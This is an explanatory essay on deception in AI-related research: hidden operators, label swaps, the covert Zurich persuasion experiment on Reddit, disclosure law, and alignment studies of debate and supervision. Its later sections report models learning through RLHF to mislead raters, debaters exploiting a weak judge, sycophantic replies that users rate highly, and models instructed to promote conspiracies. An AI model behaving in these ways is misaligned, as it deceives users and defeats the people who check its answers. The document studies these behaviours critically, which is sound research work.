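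A hidden operator mainly puts participants' privacy and dignity at risk, because people may say things to a machine that they would not say to a person. Some teams insulted Vero, the supposed AI on their video call, and then learned that a person had been listening. Ben is unlikely to mind that a student read his travel plans, but he might mind very much if he had confided in an "AI counsellor". In that case, the researchers could hardly say that they had no reason to expect embarrassment. They should at least tell him who heard or read his words, and let him delete them.

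### Why economists don't lie to participants

Experimental economists follow a stricter norm. Collins quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who wrote in 2019 that deception by "acts of commission" was "factually banned" in economics laboratories. An act of commission means telling people something false, rather than leaving something out. No law requires the ban, but Collins says economists who break it shouldn't expect to publish. Under this norm, they couldn't present a scripted answer as the work of an AI, or an AI as a person. A neutral label may be acceptable, since it only leaves something out.

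One of economists' concerns is that people who suspect deception will behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, actors gave obviously wrong answers to see whether a real participant would agree. Collins notes that participants who believed they were being deceived were less likely to conform.

They also worry about spillover, meaning that people deceived in one study may trust researchers less in the next. Many people on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk take part in studies for much of the day. Economists recruit from the same platforms as researchers who study how people use computers, so deception in one field could spoil the other's data.

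Experiments have produced different results on whether deceiving participants affects later studies. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, deceived some participants and later invited them to further experiments. Deception affected who came back and, to a lesser extent, how they behaved. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2020), in *The Importance of Being Honest?*, found little sign that past deception or current suspicion changed people's behaviour in common economic tasks. These results are compatible if deception mainly drives people away, because a study of those who still take part would miss those who left.

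Both papers also appeared before ChatGPT. Since then, participants may have learned from debriefings that a "person" in an online study can be a machine, which is much more specific than learning that researchers sometimes lie. Ballot and colleagues told some participants they were talking to a human, and about a third of those participants doubted it. Earlier deception could have contributed to those doubts, but so could the chatbot's style.

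### How people react to the truth

A debriefing can upset people. Oregon State warns that they may feel ashamed or manipulated, or become suspicious of research in general. If a study runs for weeks, participants who finish early may also tell others what it is about. A committee may therefore let researchers delay the debriefing, though the delay should be shorter when the risk is higher. Canadian researchers should debrief participants before removing names from the data, because afterward they may be unable to find and delete a particular person's answers.

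There is little direct evidence of how participants react when they learn of a hidden AI or operator. In the study by Tozadore and colleagues, children rated a robot as less intelligent once they knew that a person had controlled it, but their ratings of the robot are weak evidence about whether they felt wronged.

Nasir and colleagues tested what happens if the robot reveals its operator at the start. In their experiment, 29 adults each played three rounds of Connect 4 with the robot's advice. The advice was good in the first and third rounds but slightly worse than the best in the second, which the players were bound to lose. Over all three rounds, people followed the advice about equally often whatever the robot had said about itself.

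In the second round, people who had heard that the robot was autonomous followed its advice less than people who had heard nothing. In the third, people who knew about the operator followed the robot's advice less. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and with 9 to 11 people in each group and many tests, chance could easily explain them. The experiment does show that people will spend half an hour with a robot they know has an operator.

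It also suggests that participants may not believe a researcher who reveals the operator in a debriefing. Of the 11 people whom the robot told about its operator, only three thought afterwards that a human was controlling it. Oregon State uses the word "dehoaxing" for convincing people that they were deceived, and notes that this may take a demonstration as well as a statement. After a Wizard of Oz study, researchers could introduce the operator and show how the controls work.

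Finding out about the AI late can also damage trust in the organisation responsible, as the experiment by Long and colleagues suggested. Like the people who read that the CDC had kept quiet about using AI, participants in a debriefing learn both that there was an AI and that someone chose to hide it. Researchers can at least explain why they hid the AI and point to the warning in the consent form, if there was one.

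### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, between November 2024 and March 2025. They didn't tell anyone or give members a consent form. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta".

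Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers said they had created 13 accounts, while other reports put the number in the dozens. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas, or about eight per 100 comments. That rate alone can't show whether the AI was more persuasive than the forum's human members.

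The AI's accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas in response to false testimony. An openly labelled chatbot can make the same arguments, but it can't offer personal experience as evidence.

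The university's ethics committee for arts and social sciences considered the proposal in April 2024. Swissinfo reports that the study was one of four submitted together, and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed it.

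The researchers described this differently. The Washington Post (2025) reports their argument that the committee had approved the approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. They also said that:

- disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible
- people on the forum ask for arguments against their views
- a researcher had checked every comment for harm
- the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, for which they apologised

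The forum's volunteer moderators told its members about the experiment on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. They said the accounts had impersonated people and manipulated members who had never agreed to take part. The moderators had helped other research teams that asked first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Willison quotes their reply that "it has not been done before" was no excuse.

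At first the university largely stood by the study. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they apologised for the discomfort and permanently stopped using the data.

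Reddit removed the accounts and their comments, and its chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action. The university promised to investigate and review how it assesses such studies, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The ethics committee announced a stricter review process.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still do its job if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. She, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias also called the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, though they support public-interest experiments that are done openly. Angeliki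 Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Post that high social value can justify deception, but that researchers should involve the communities they plan to study.

American and Canadian rules did not bind a Swiss team, but they help identify what went wrong. The American exemption would not have applied, because nobody had agreed to be misled. To get a waiver, the researchers would have had to show that the research was impracticable without one and that it posed only minimal risk. Minimal risk is doubtful when a machine posing as a rape victim may be replying to a real victim.

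The researchers had a reasonable argument for not warning each member, since people who know they are in an AI study may read every comment with suspicion. But they could still have asked the moderators for permission. The moderators might have refused because the forum banned AI-generated comments, but that was a poor reason not to ask them.

The experiment's best defence is that propagandists and scammers won't disclose their AI either, so only a covert test can show what they could achieve. This is a good reason to measure Y(M,h), the response to an AI that passes as a person, but it doesn't show that the researchers needed to post false accounts of sexual assault or to use a community that had banned AI comments.

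### When the law requires disclosure

European Union law now also requires disclosure. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must ensure that users are informed that they are dealing with an AI, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect days before Article 50 applied, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the duty to tell people about chatbots began as planned.

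Providers do not have to disclose an AI if its nature is obvious, in context, to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Belief checks offer some evidence of when people find it obvious. Almost everyone recognised Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot without a label, but participants in the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied did not recognise most of their AI teammates. A company could plausibly call the AI obvious in the first setting but not in the second. The share of participants who recognised the AI does not settle the question, however, because the test is whether it would be obvious to a reasonable person.

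The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A chatbot that a university builds for one laboratory experiment probably qualifies, although this is less clear if it runs on a commercial model such as GPT-5. A second exemption covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company that secretly tries out a sales bot on real customers could not rely on it. Researchers still need ethics approval even where the Act does not apply.

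Article 50 does not affect a classic Wizard of Oz study, in which a person plays an AI, because the article covers AI that people might mistake for a person. Other disclosure laws can be narrower. California's 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

These laws change what a blinded study can tell us about deployment. Where the law requires disclosure, a study of an undisclosed AI describes unlawful or covert use, not an ordinary product. A company in the EU could not lawfully offer patients a chatbot that posed as a doctor, so the relevant lead in trust in the medical example is the 0.46 points with honest labels, not the 0.82 points under a physician label. The same limit applies to the sales calls in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, where the chatbot matched proficient workers when customers took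 it for a person.

A neutral label is less of a problem when people recognise the AI anyway, and the law may not require a label if it is obvious enough that the system is an AI.

Article 50 requires providers to disclose that a system is an AI, but not what its hidden instructions direct it to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr contrast this with the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors but do not govern chatbots. Other laws may forbid particular kinds of manipulation, but a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI without disclosing its aim can comply with Article 50. A study that hides only the aim may therefore reflect how a lawful product works.

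## How can a study answer the same question with less deception?

Under the American psychologists' code and the Canadian policy, researchers should look for a more open design before they deceive anyone. Whether a more open design will work depends on the contrast they want to measure. They can study some questions without making false statements, but for others they have to use a label that does not match the source.

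### Honest labels

The simplest alternative is to assign participants at random to a real human or a real AI and tell them truthfully which they have. The difference between the two groups is D, the deployment contrast. In the medical example, two groups would have been enough to find the chatbot's 0.46-point lead in trust. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman similarly note in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that drug research in which patients know what they are getting is closer to ordinary medical practice than a double-blind trial is.

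The main practical cost is the human side. If users would otherwise ask a doctor, the researchers need doctors, not other participants.

With honest labels, researchers also can't separate the effect of the content from the effect of the source's identity. If patients trust a labelled chatbot less than a doctor, the chatbot's developer won't know whether the answers or the label caused the difference. To find out, researchers have to change the label while keeping the content the same, which usually means a label swap.

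When advice is very short, such as a yes-or-no answer, a person and an AI will often agree. Researchers can collect answers from both, keep the cases where they match, and truthfully attribute each answer to either one. Those cases may be easier than the rest, though, and the method doesn't work for a 200-word medical answer, because a doctor and a chatbot won't write the same 200 words.

### Telling people the odds

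Researchers can also tell participants that their adviser may be a person or an AI, give the true odds, and assign the adviser at random. Everyone reads the same true statement, so comparing participants who got the AI with those who got the human gives a blinded contrast, like B but without a false label. As with a neutral label, the result may differ from D. The statement also encourages people to look for signs of a machine, and few real products include one like it.

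Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, combined honest labels with stated odds. Their 1,395 British participants bid against an opponent for a 100-point prize over 30 rounds. Both bidders paid their final bid, but only the higher bidder won the prize, so bids could easily exceed the prize's value. The opponent was another participant, an AI trained to imitate human bidders, or an AI trained to play optimally. Some participants were told which type they faced, and others were told it was one of two types, each equally likely. The rest were told only that they faced "an AI" or "an opponent".

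Every statement was true. Ferraz and Houf therefore had no group that faced a human under an AI label, or the reverse. When participants knew nothing about their opponent and faced a human, the median closing price was 56.2 points. From there, they estimated these changes:

| Change | Effect on the median price |
|---|---|
| Told the opponent was or might be human | +6.7 |
| Told it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |
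| Told it was or might be an AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3, not significant |
| Told it was or might be "an AI" | −3.2, not significant |
| Actually faced either AI | −9.3 |

These estimates imply a price of 62.9 points against an openly labelled human and 38.1 against an openly labelled optimising AI, so D is about −25 points. A study that gave everyone the same description would have found only the −9.3-point difference.

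Ferraz and Houf could separate the effect of the opponent from that of the description because most descriptions appeared with more than one kind of opponent. For example, some people told "human or AI" faced a human and others faced an AI. But in their statistical model they assumed that a description has the same effect whoever the opponent is, so that I is zero. A study with all four combinations could have tested that assumption. They also treated "is human" and "might be human" as the same message.

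The design had other drawbacks. Ferraz and Houf had to build two working AIs, which they trained on the bids of 206 human pairs. They also gave everyone in a session the same description, so other differences between the sessions, which ran from 10 February to 22 March, could have affected the results.

Even a true label can suggest too much, as "algorithm" may have in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. The second AI really was trained to play optimally, but it won only 49.9% of its rounds and usually finished with a negative balance.

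Participants may also disbelieve the truth. Among those correctly told that their opponent was human, 61.4% guessed at the end that it had been an AI, even though a correct guess earned them 15 pence. They may have formed this belief only during the bidding or when they read the question. Researchers still need to check what participants believe, even when they have told them the truth.

### Real mistakes at a chosen rate

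Many researchers script an AI to control how often it is wrong. They can get much of that control with a real model by choosing the model or the cases.

*More Isn't Always Better* trained many decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the data, and tested them on 50 new cases. It kept only the trees that got exactly 35 right, so each AI adviser was 70% accurate and made its own mistakes. Collins mentions that researchers can also weaken a model by withholding some of the data from it, which gives the person information the model lacks.

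In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of how clinicians use AI predictions, the researchers chose which cases to show. Each clinician saw six cases with AI input, three from a set of 23 patients whose predictions included errors and three from a set of 22 patients whose predictions were all accurate. This even split gave the researchers enough mistakes to test their hypotheses.

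Researchers can measure Y(M,m) by using a real model and labeling it honestly, whereas a Wizard of Oz study can only approximate that level. They still need a human group to get D. If they sample at random from the model's actual mistakes, they also preserve its pattern of errors, including any tendency to fail on hard questions.

The drawback is that mistakes become more common than in the real product, so the results need adjusting. Suppose half the answers in a study are wrong and participants accept 40% of those, so they accept a mistake in 20% of all cases. If the product is wrong only 5% of the time, the same acceptance rate means that users accept a mistake in 2% of cases (0.05 × 0.40). The true figure may well be higher, because people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to check. Researchers should also tell participants how accurate the answers in the study are, not how accurate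 the product usually is.

### Asking permission to mislead

Some questions still need a false label. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) ran ten rounds of a game for money in which every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players could see their two opponents' labels but not their own. This design measures the effect of the label itself. With honest labels, the players labelled as AI would have been real AIs, and any difference could have come from how they played.

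Researchers who need a label swap can at least use authorised deception. It allows all four combinations of source and label, so it can identify B, W, I and D. In *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, for instance, psychologists warned all participants that they might be incompletely informed. They then gave each person either a mental training or a control training, told some people in each group that they had the other, and debriefed everyone afterwards.

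Miller and colleagues suggest that the consent form warn participants more frankly, by stating that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". It would also state that an ethics committee has checked the form's description of the main risks, and that participants will get an explanation at the end.

The two experiments that Miller and colleagues describe found no sign that warning people about possible deception makes them suspicious and spoils the results. In the first, Holmes and Bennett falsely told psychology students to expect painful electric shocks. Students who had heard that experiments occasionally involve deception were just as anxious as the rest, and their pulse and breathing were no different. In the second, Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a rape trial and told some of them the wrong verdict. Warning half of them that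 they might be "purposefully misinformed" did not change how they assigned responsibility.

This evidence is thin, because psychology students may expect deception whether or not anyone warns them, and 68 people are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* also points out that participants will want to guess which part of the study is false. In a study of AI advice, the adviser's identity is an obvious guess. Researchers could test how much the warning matters by giving it to a random half of their participants, as Miller and colleagues propose for placebo research.

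A warning might also put people off taking part, though one clinical study found no substantial effect on enrolment. Miller and colleagues argue that if many people did refuse, it would show that they don't want to be deceived, and so wouldn't justify deceiving them without asking.

### Saying openly that the AI is simulated

Researchers can tell participants that a person is standing in for a planned AI and ask them to act as if they were using the finished system. This takes few resources and involves no deception, but participants know they are dealing with a human, so the study cannot identify B, W or D. It suits early questions about how an interface should work.

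It is less suitable for studying how people talk to machines. In the Connect 4 experiment by Nasir and colleagues, what the robot said about its operator seemed to affect how fully people answered it.

### How many people does it take?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. To reach that, the true effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 ensures that 80% of estimates get that far.

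Let n be the number of people in each group, or cell, and d the size of the effect in standard deviations. A difference between two cells, such as D, has a standard error of √(2/n). The interaction combines four averages, each with its own random error, so its standard error is √(4/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

- for a difference between two cells, n = 2(2.8)²/d²
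- for an interaction between four cells, n = 4(2.8)²/d²

If D is 0.3, then n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 people in each of two cells. If the interaction is half that size, 0.15, then n = 4 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 1,394 people in each of four cells.

| Effect | Size in standard deviations | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 175 | 350 |
| D | 0.15 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Interaction | 0.30 | 349 | 1,396 |
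| Interaction | 0.15 | 1,394 | 5,576 |

Detecting an interaction of 0.15 takes about 16 times as many people in total as detecting a D of 0.3. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. With the same total number of people, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which multiplies the sample needed by four. Assuming that the interaction is half the size of the main effect multiplies it by four again. The assumption of half the size is only a starting point. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes 12 types of interaction and recommends sample sizes for them.

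Researchers who split the original 350 people into four cells would have a 10% chance of detecting the interaction of 0.15. If they got a significant result, the estimate would on average be more than three times the true size. With 175 people in each cell, the chance is still only about 17%, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore be compatible with an interaction as large as D.

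The study of medical answers by Ruben and colleagues analysed data from 1,454 people, but its cells were uneven in size. With cells that uneven, even an analysis of individual ratings would have had 80% power to detect an interaction only if it was about 0.31 standard deviations or larger.

Finding no significant interaction in a small study is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter. Even an interaction of exactly zero would not show that labels have no effect, as the trust ratings of the medical answers illustrate.

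According to the statistics blog Data Colada, researchers also commonly make the opposite mistake of concluding that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in one but not in the other. For example, a label could lower trust by 0.20 points for an AI's messages and 0.18 for a human's, with only the first drop reaching significance. Researchers need to test the difference between the two effects directly.

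The first formula also shows that the small experiments above could reliably detect only fairly large differences. With 34 people in each half, Wiener and Erker had 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.68 standard deviations. Nasir and colleagues had about ten people per group, which raised that threshold to about 1.25. A team that can recruit 400 participants and wants to know about deployment would do better to split them between two honestly labelled groups than across all four combinations.

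### What a report should state

Readers can tell which contrast a study measured only if the paper describes the concealment in detail. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots and found that most left out basic facts about the operator. Only 3.7% reported measuring the operator's errors, and 5.4% reported training the operator beforehand. Although 90.7% limited what the operator could make the robot do, only 11% limited what the operator could perceive. As a result, many of the robots may have understood people better than an autonomous robot could.

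Riek proposed a list of questions for authors to answer. They include how many operators there were, whether they knew the hypothesis, what instructions participants received and whether the simulation convinced them. Her list was for robots with hidden operators, but much of it applies to hidden AIs and label swaps too. Recent studies suggest some additions. A report should give:

- **The exact wording participants saw.** "An AI" had no detectable effect on bidding in the experiment by Ferraz and Houf, while "AI trained to play optimally" lowered prices by 8.8 points. A paper that called both "the AI label" would hide this.
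- **The actual source in every condition.** For a model, this means the version and its full instructions. For a hidden operator, it includes what the person could see and hear.
- **The delay and length of replies.** Ferraz and Houf designed their AIs to bid at a human pace, but measured a median delay of 1.07 seconds for the AIs and 0.68 for human opponents.
- **The wording and timing of belief checks.** The bargaining study asked people to recall their opponents' labels and, in a separate question at the end, whether they had doubted that the players labelled as AI were AI systems. Of the 2,227 who answered the second question, 9.2% said they had.
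- **Exclusions by condition.** Authors should state how many people they assigned to each cell, how many failed each check and how many they analysed. If they drop doubters, they should also give the result with everyone included.
- **The debriefing.** Authors should say what they revealed, when they revealed it and how many people then withdrew their data. In the bargaining study, the researchers told participants explicitly that every player had been human.

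## How should alignment user studies be read in this light?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Many plans for it depend on human judgement. For example, raters pick the better of two answers, and developers train a model on their choices. An alignment user study is an experiment that tests whether people can supervise, correct or resist an AI.

In alignment user studies, some researchers have people stand in for AI systems that nobody can build yet. Others hide which model wrote an answer, or tell participants that they are talking to an AI but not what it has been instructed to do. How well a study's results apply to deployed systems depends on which of these the researchers did.

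### People in place of AI debaters

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which answer is right. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a judge can find the right answer to questions they couldn't have answered alone.

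In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) asked whether people are good enough judges for this to work. Language models of the time could not hold such a debate, so they proposed that people act as the debaters as well as the judges. They called this a variant of the Wizard of Oz technique in which the replacements "will not be secret". In the earlier notation, researchers would measure Y(H,h), the judge's accuracy with people known to be people, to forecast Y(M,m), the accuracy with AIs known to be AIs. The error in that forecast is D itself.

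Irving and Askell tried a simple version. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge could see only the rectangles the players drew, plus a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell doubted that this would hold for AI. A human liar would struggle if the judge asked both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, but an AI might invent details as quickly as an honest player could name real ones.

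A human liar's voice, face or pauses can also give them away. Subject experts may have little practice at lying, or may not want to do it well. These factors all make honesty look like a better strategy than it would be between two AIs, so the main danger is concluding that debate works when it doesn't. Irving and Askell thought a negative result might be easier to believe, since they expected alignment to get harder as AI becomes more capable.

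But human debaters can also make debate look worse than it is. In one informal trial about computer science, the judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, but a better debater might have noticed and corrected it.

### The first large test

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The judge had to answer a hard question about a science-fiction story without having read it. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations. Debaters defending a wrong answer tended to take longer to write, so the judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were finished.

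For comparison, the researchers used what they called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has been assigned the wrong answer half the time. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges were always people, and they chose the right answer in the following shares of sessions:

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
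| Human | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

Irving and Askell hoped that relative results, such as one format beating another, would carry over to AI even if exact accuracies did not. Here they didn't carry over. Replacing people with GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 6 points in debate and raised it by 6 points in consultancy, so the human experiment overestimated debate's advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 by 12 points. But that gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also introduced consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the project, when the mix of participants had changed.

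GPT-4 was bad at lying, which probably explains much of the pattern. Judges believed the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human consultant argued for it, but 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer than when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. These 2023 results are the reverse of what Irving and Askell had worried about, which was that people would lie less well than an AI.

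The judges were also unlike ordinary users. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, so they knew the debaters' tactics from both roles. They saw the correct answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by how much confidence they had placed in it. The 84% figure is therefore better evidence about trained supervisors than about members of the public who ask a chatbot a question.

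### AI debaters and human judges

Researchers no longer need people to play the debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to argue about claims such as that homemade cloth masks block the COVID-19 virus less well than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies.

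Some of that 10-point advantage may come from differences between the judges. All 68 did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more careful as a group and had more practice. Both groups had similar accuracy at the start, but that doesn't rule this out, because someone can be good at weighing arguments without knowing much about COVID-19.

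In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known science, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. Only the first change was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two formats differ. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve.

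Another weakness is that no subject experts checked the answer key. For example, Carro and colleagues marked the general statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" as true, though a well-informed person could reasonably disagree.

Still, the results of both experiments were in the same direction as the 2023 result with human debaters. Michael and colleagues had predicted that as AI systems became more skilled, debate would help judges more and a lone consultant would mislead them more. So far, the results with human debaters look like a better guide to later models than the results with GPT-4. This supports Irving and Askell's proposal, but only modestly, because the later experiments used different questions, judges and rules.

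Some researchers have replaced the judges with models too, and the evidence suggests that this changes the result. Rahman and colleagues gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of real participants, and these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Studies with simulated judges may be useful for choosing an automatic supervisor, but they can't replace tests on people.

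### An adviser that is wrong half the time

Even with real AI advisers and real human judges, consultancy differs from deployment because the researchers choose which answer the adviser defends. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that this puts consultancy at a disadvantage. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses the answer itself.

The counts that Rahman and colleagues report show how much this matters. Their judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Since it was wrong about half the time, they were right in about 60% of sessions overall. Suppose people responded in the same way to an AI that is right 90% of the time. They would be right in

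0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.37 = 0.79

or 79% of cases. The 0.37 is the share of judges who reach the right answer despite wrong advice. The same behaviour therefore gives an accuracy of 60% or 79%, depending on how often the adviser is wrong. The second figure looks much better, but these judges would have done better still by always following the AI, which would have made them right 90% of the time.

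People would probably behave differently with a more reliable adviser, so this calculation can't replace an experiment. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report one in *Confirmation bias*. They told 192 participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which was true, since GPT-4 got 75% of the questions right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sets of arguments gave no advantage overall but helped on questions the model had got wrong.

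In their second study, participants searched online to check GPT-4's long answers, and GPT-4 guided some of them on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong.

This design is closer to deployment than consultancy is, because participants had a rough idea of the AI's accuracy and the mistakes were its own. A model's own mistakes may be harder to catch than falsehoods it has been told to defend. If a model wrongly gives 1912 as the date of a treaty, it may well give the same date however the user phrases the question. If it has been told to argue for 1912 but 1915 is the date in most of its training data, a few good questions may expose the contradiction. Judges seem to have caught GPT-4 in this way in 2023. But a model told to mislead can also choose its evidence and rhetoric to do so, so studies of assigned lies could overestimate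 or underestimate how often people catch a model's own mistakes.

### Ratings that hide the model's name

Developers often compare models by showing raters two answers to the same question, labelled only "A" and "B". If the models' names were visible, some raters would vote for the company they like or the model they expect to be best, so hiding the names is the right choice when the aim is to rank the answers. It doesn't mislead anyone about whether a machine wrote them, and because both are machine-written, any general liking or dislike of AI affects both.

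The ranking should also hold for named products if each name changes people's opinions by about the same amount. It may not hold if one company has a much better reputation than the others. Raters who recognise a model's style may also vote for the brand even when its name is hidden.

Such a ranking leaves out reliance, which can't be worked out from the votes. Suppose raters prefer model A to model B in 60% of comparisons, and both are wrong in 10% of their answers. Model A writes more confidently, so users accept 70% of its mistakes, compared with 40% of model B's. In every 1,000 answers from each model, users will accept 70 mistakes from model A, the more popular one, and 40 from model B.

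The problem gets worse when developers train models on such ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were right. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for computer programs.

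Those models are old and the raters had little time, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The mechanism still matters because it doesn't require anyone to instruct the model to deceive. According to Carro and colleagues, a similar problem has appeared in newer work on training through debate. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as the judge, and the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

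Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, raise the same difficulty. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A blind vote would have correctly identified the model people liked more, which was also the one that did more harm.

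### Hidden aims

In other experiments, people know they are talking to an AI but not what goal it has been given. The largest example here, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

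The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. In the last experiment, safeguards made a large difference in only one of the four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

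In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The instruction hardly changed how well the model reduced belief. But even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the two unrestricted versions of GPT-4o raised belief by about 11 points. A supervisor who checks each statement separately could therefore approve a misleading argument made of accurate statements.

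The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, but the researchers revealed the model's instructions only at the end. Participants whom the model had tried to convince of a theory then read that it had probably told them falsehoods, and had a second AI conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in the theory was then about 6 points lower than at the start. Because the debriefing both disclosed the deception and rebutted the claims in detail, we can't tell which of the two lowered their belief.

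For chatbots, I think hiding the aim is more realistic than hiding the identity.

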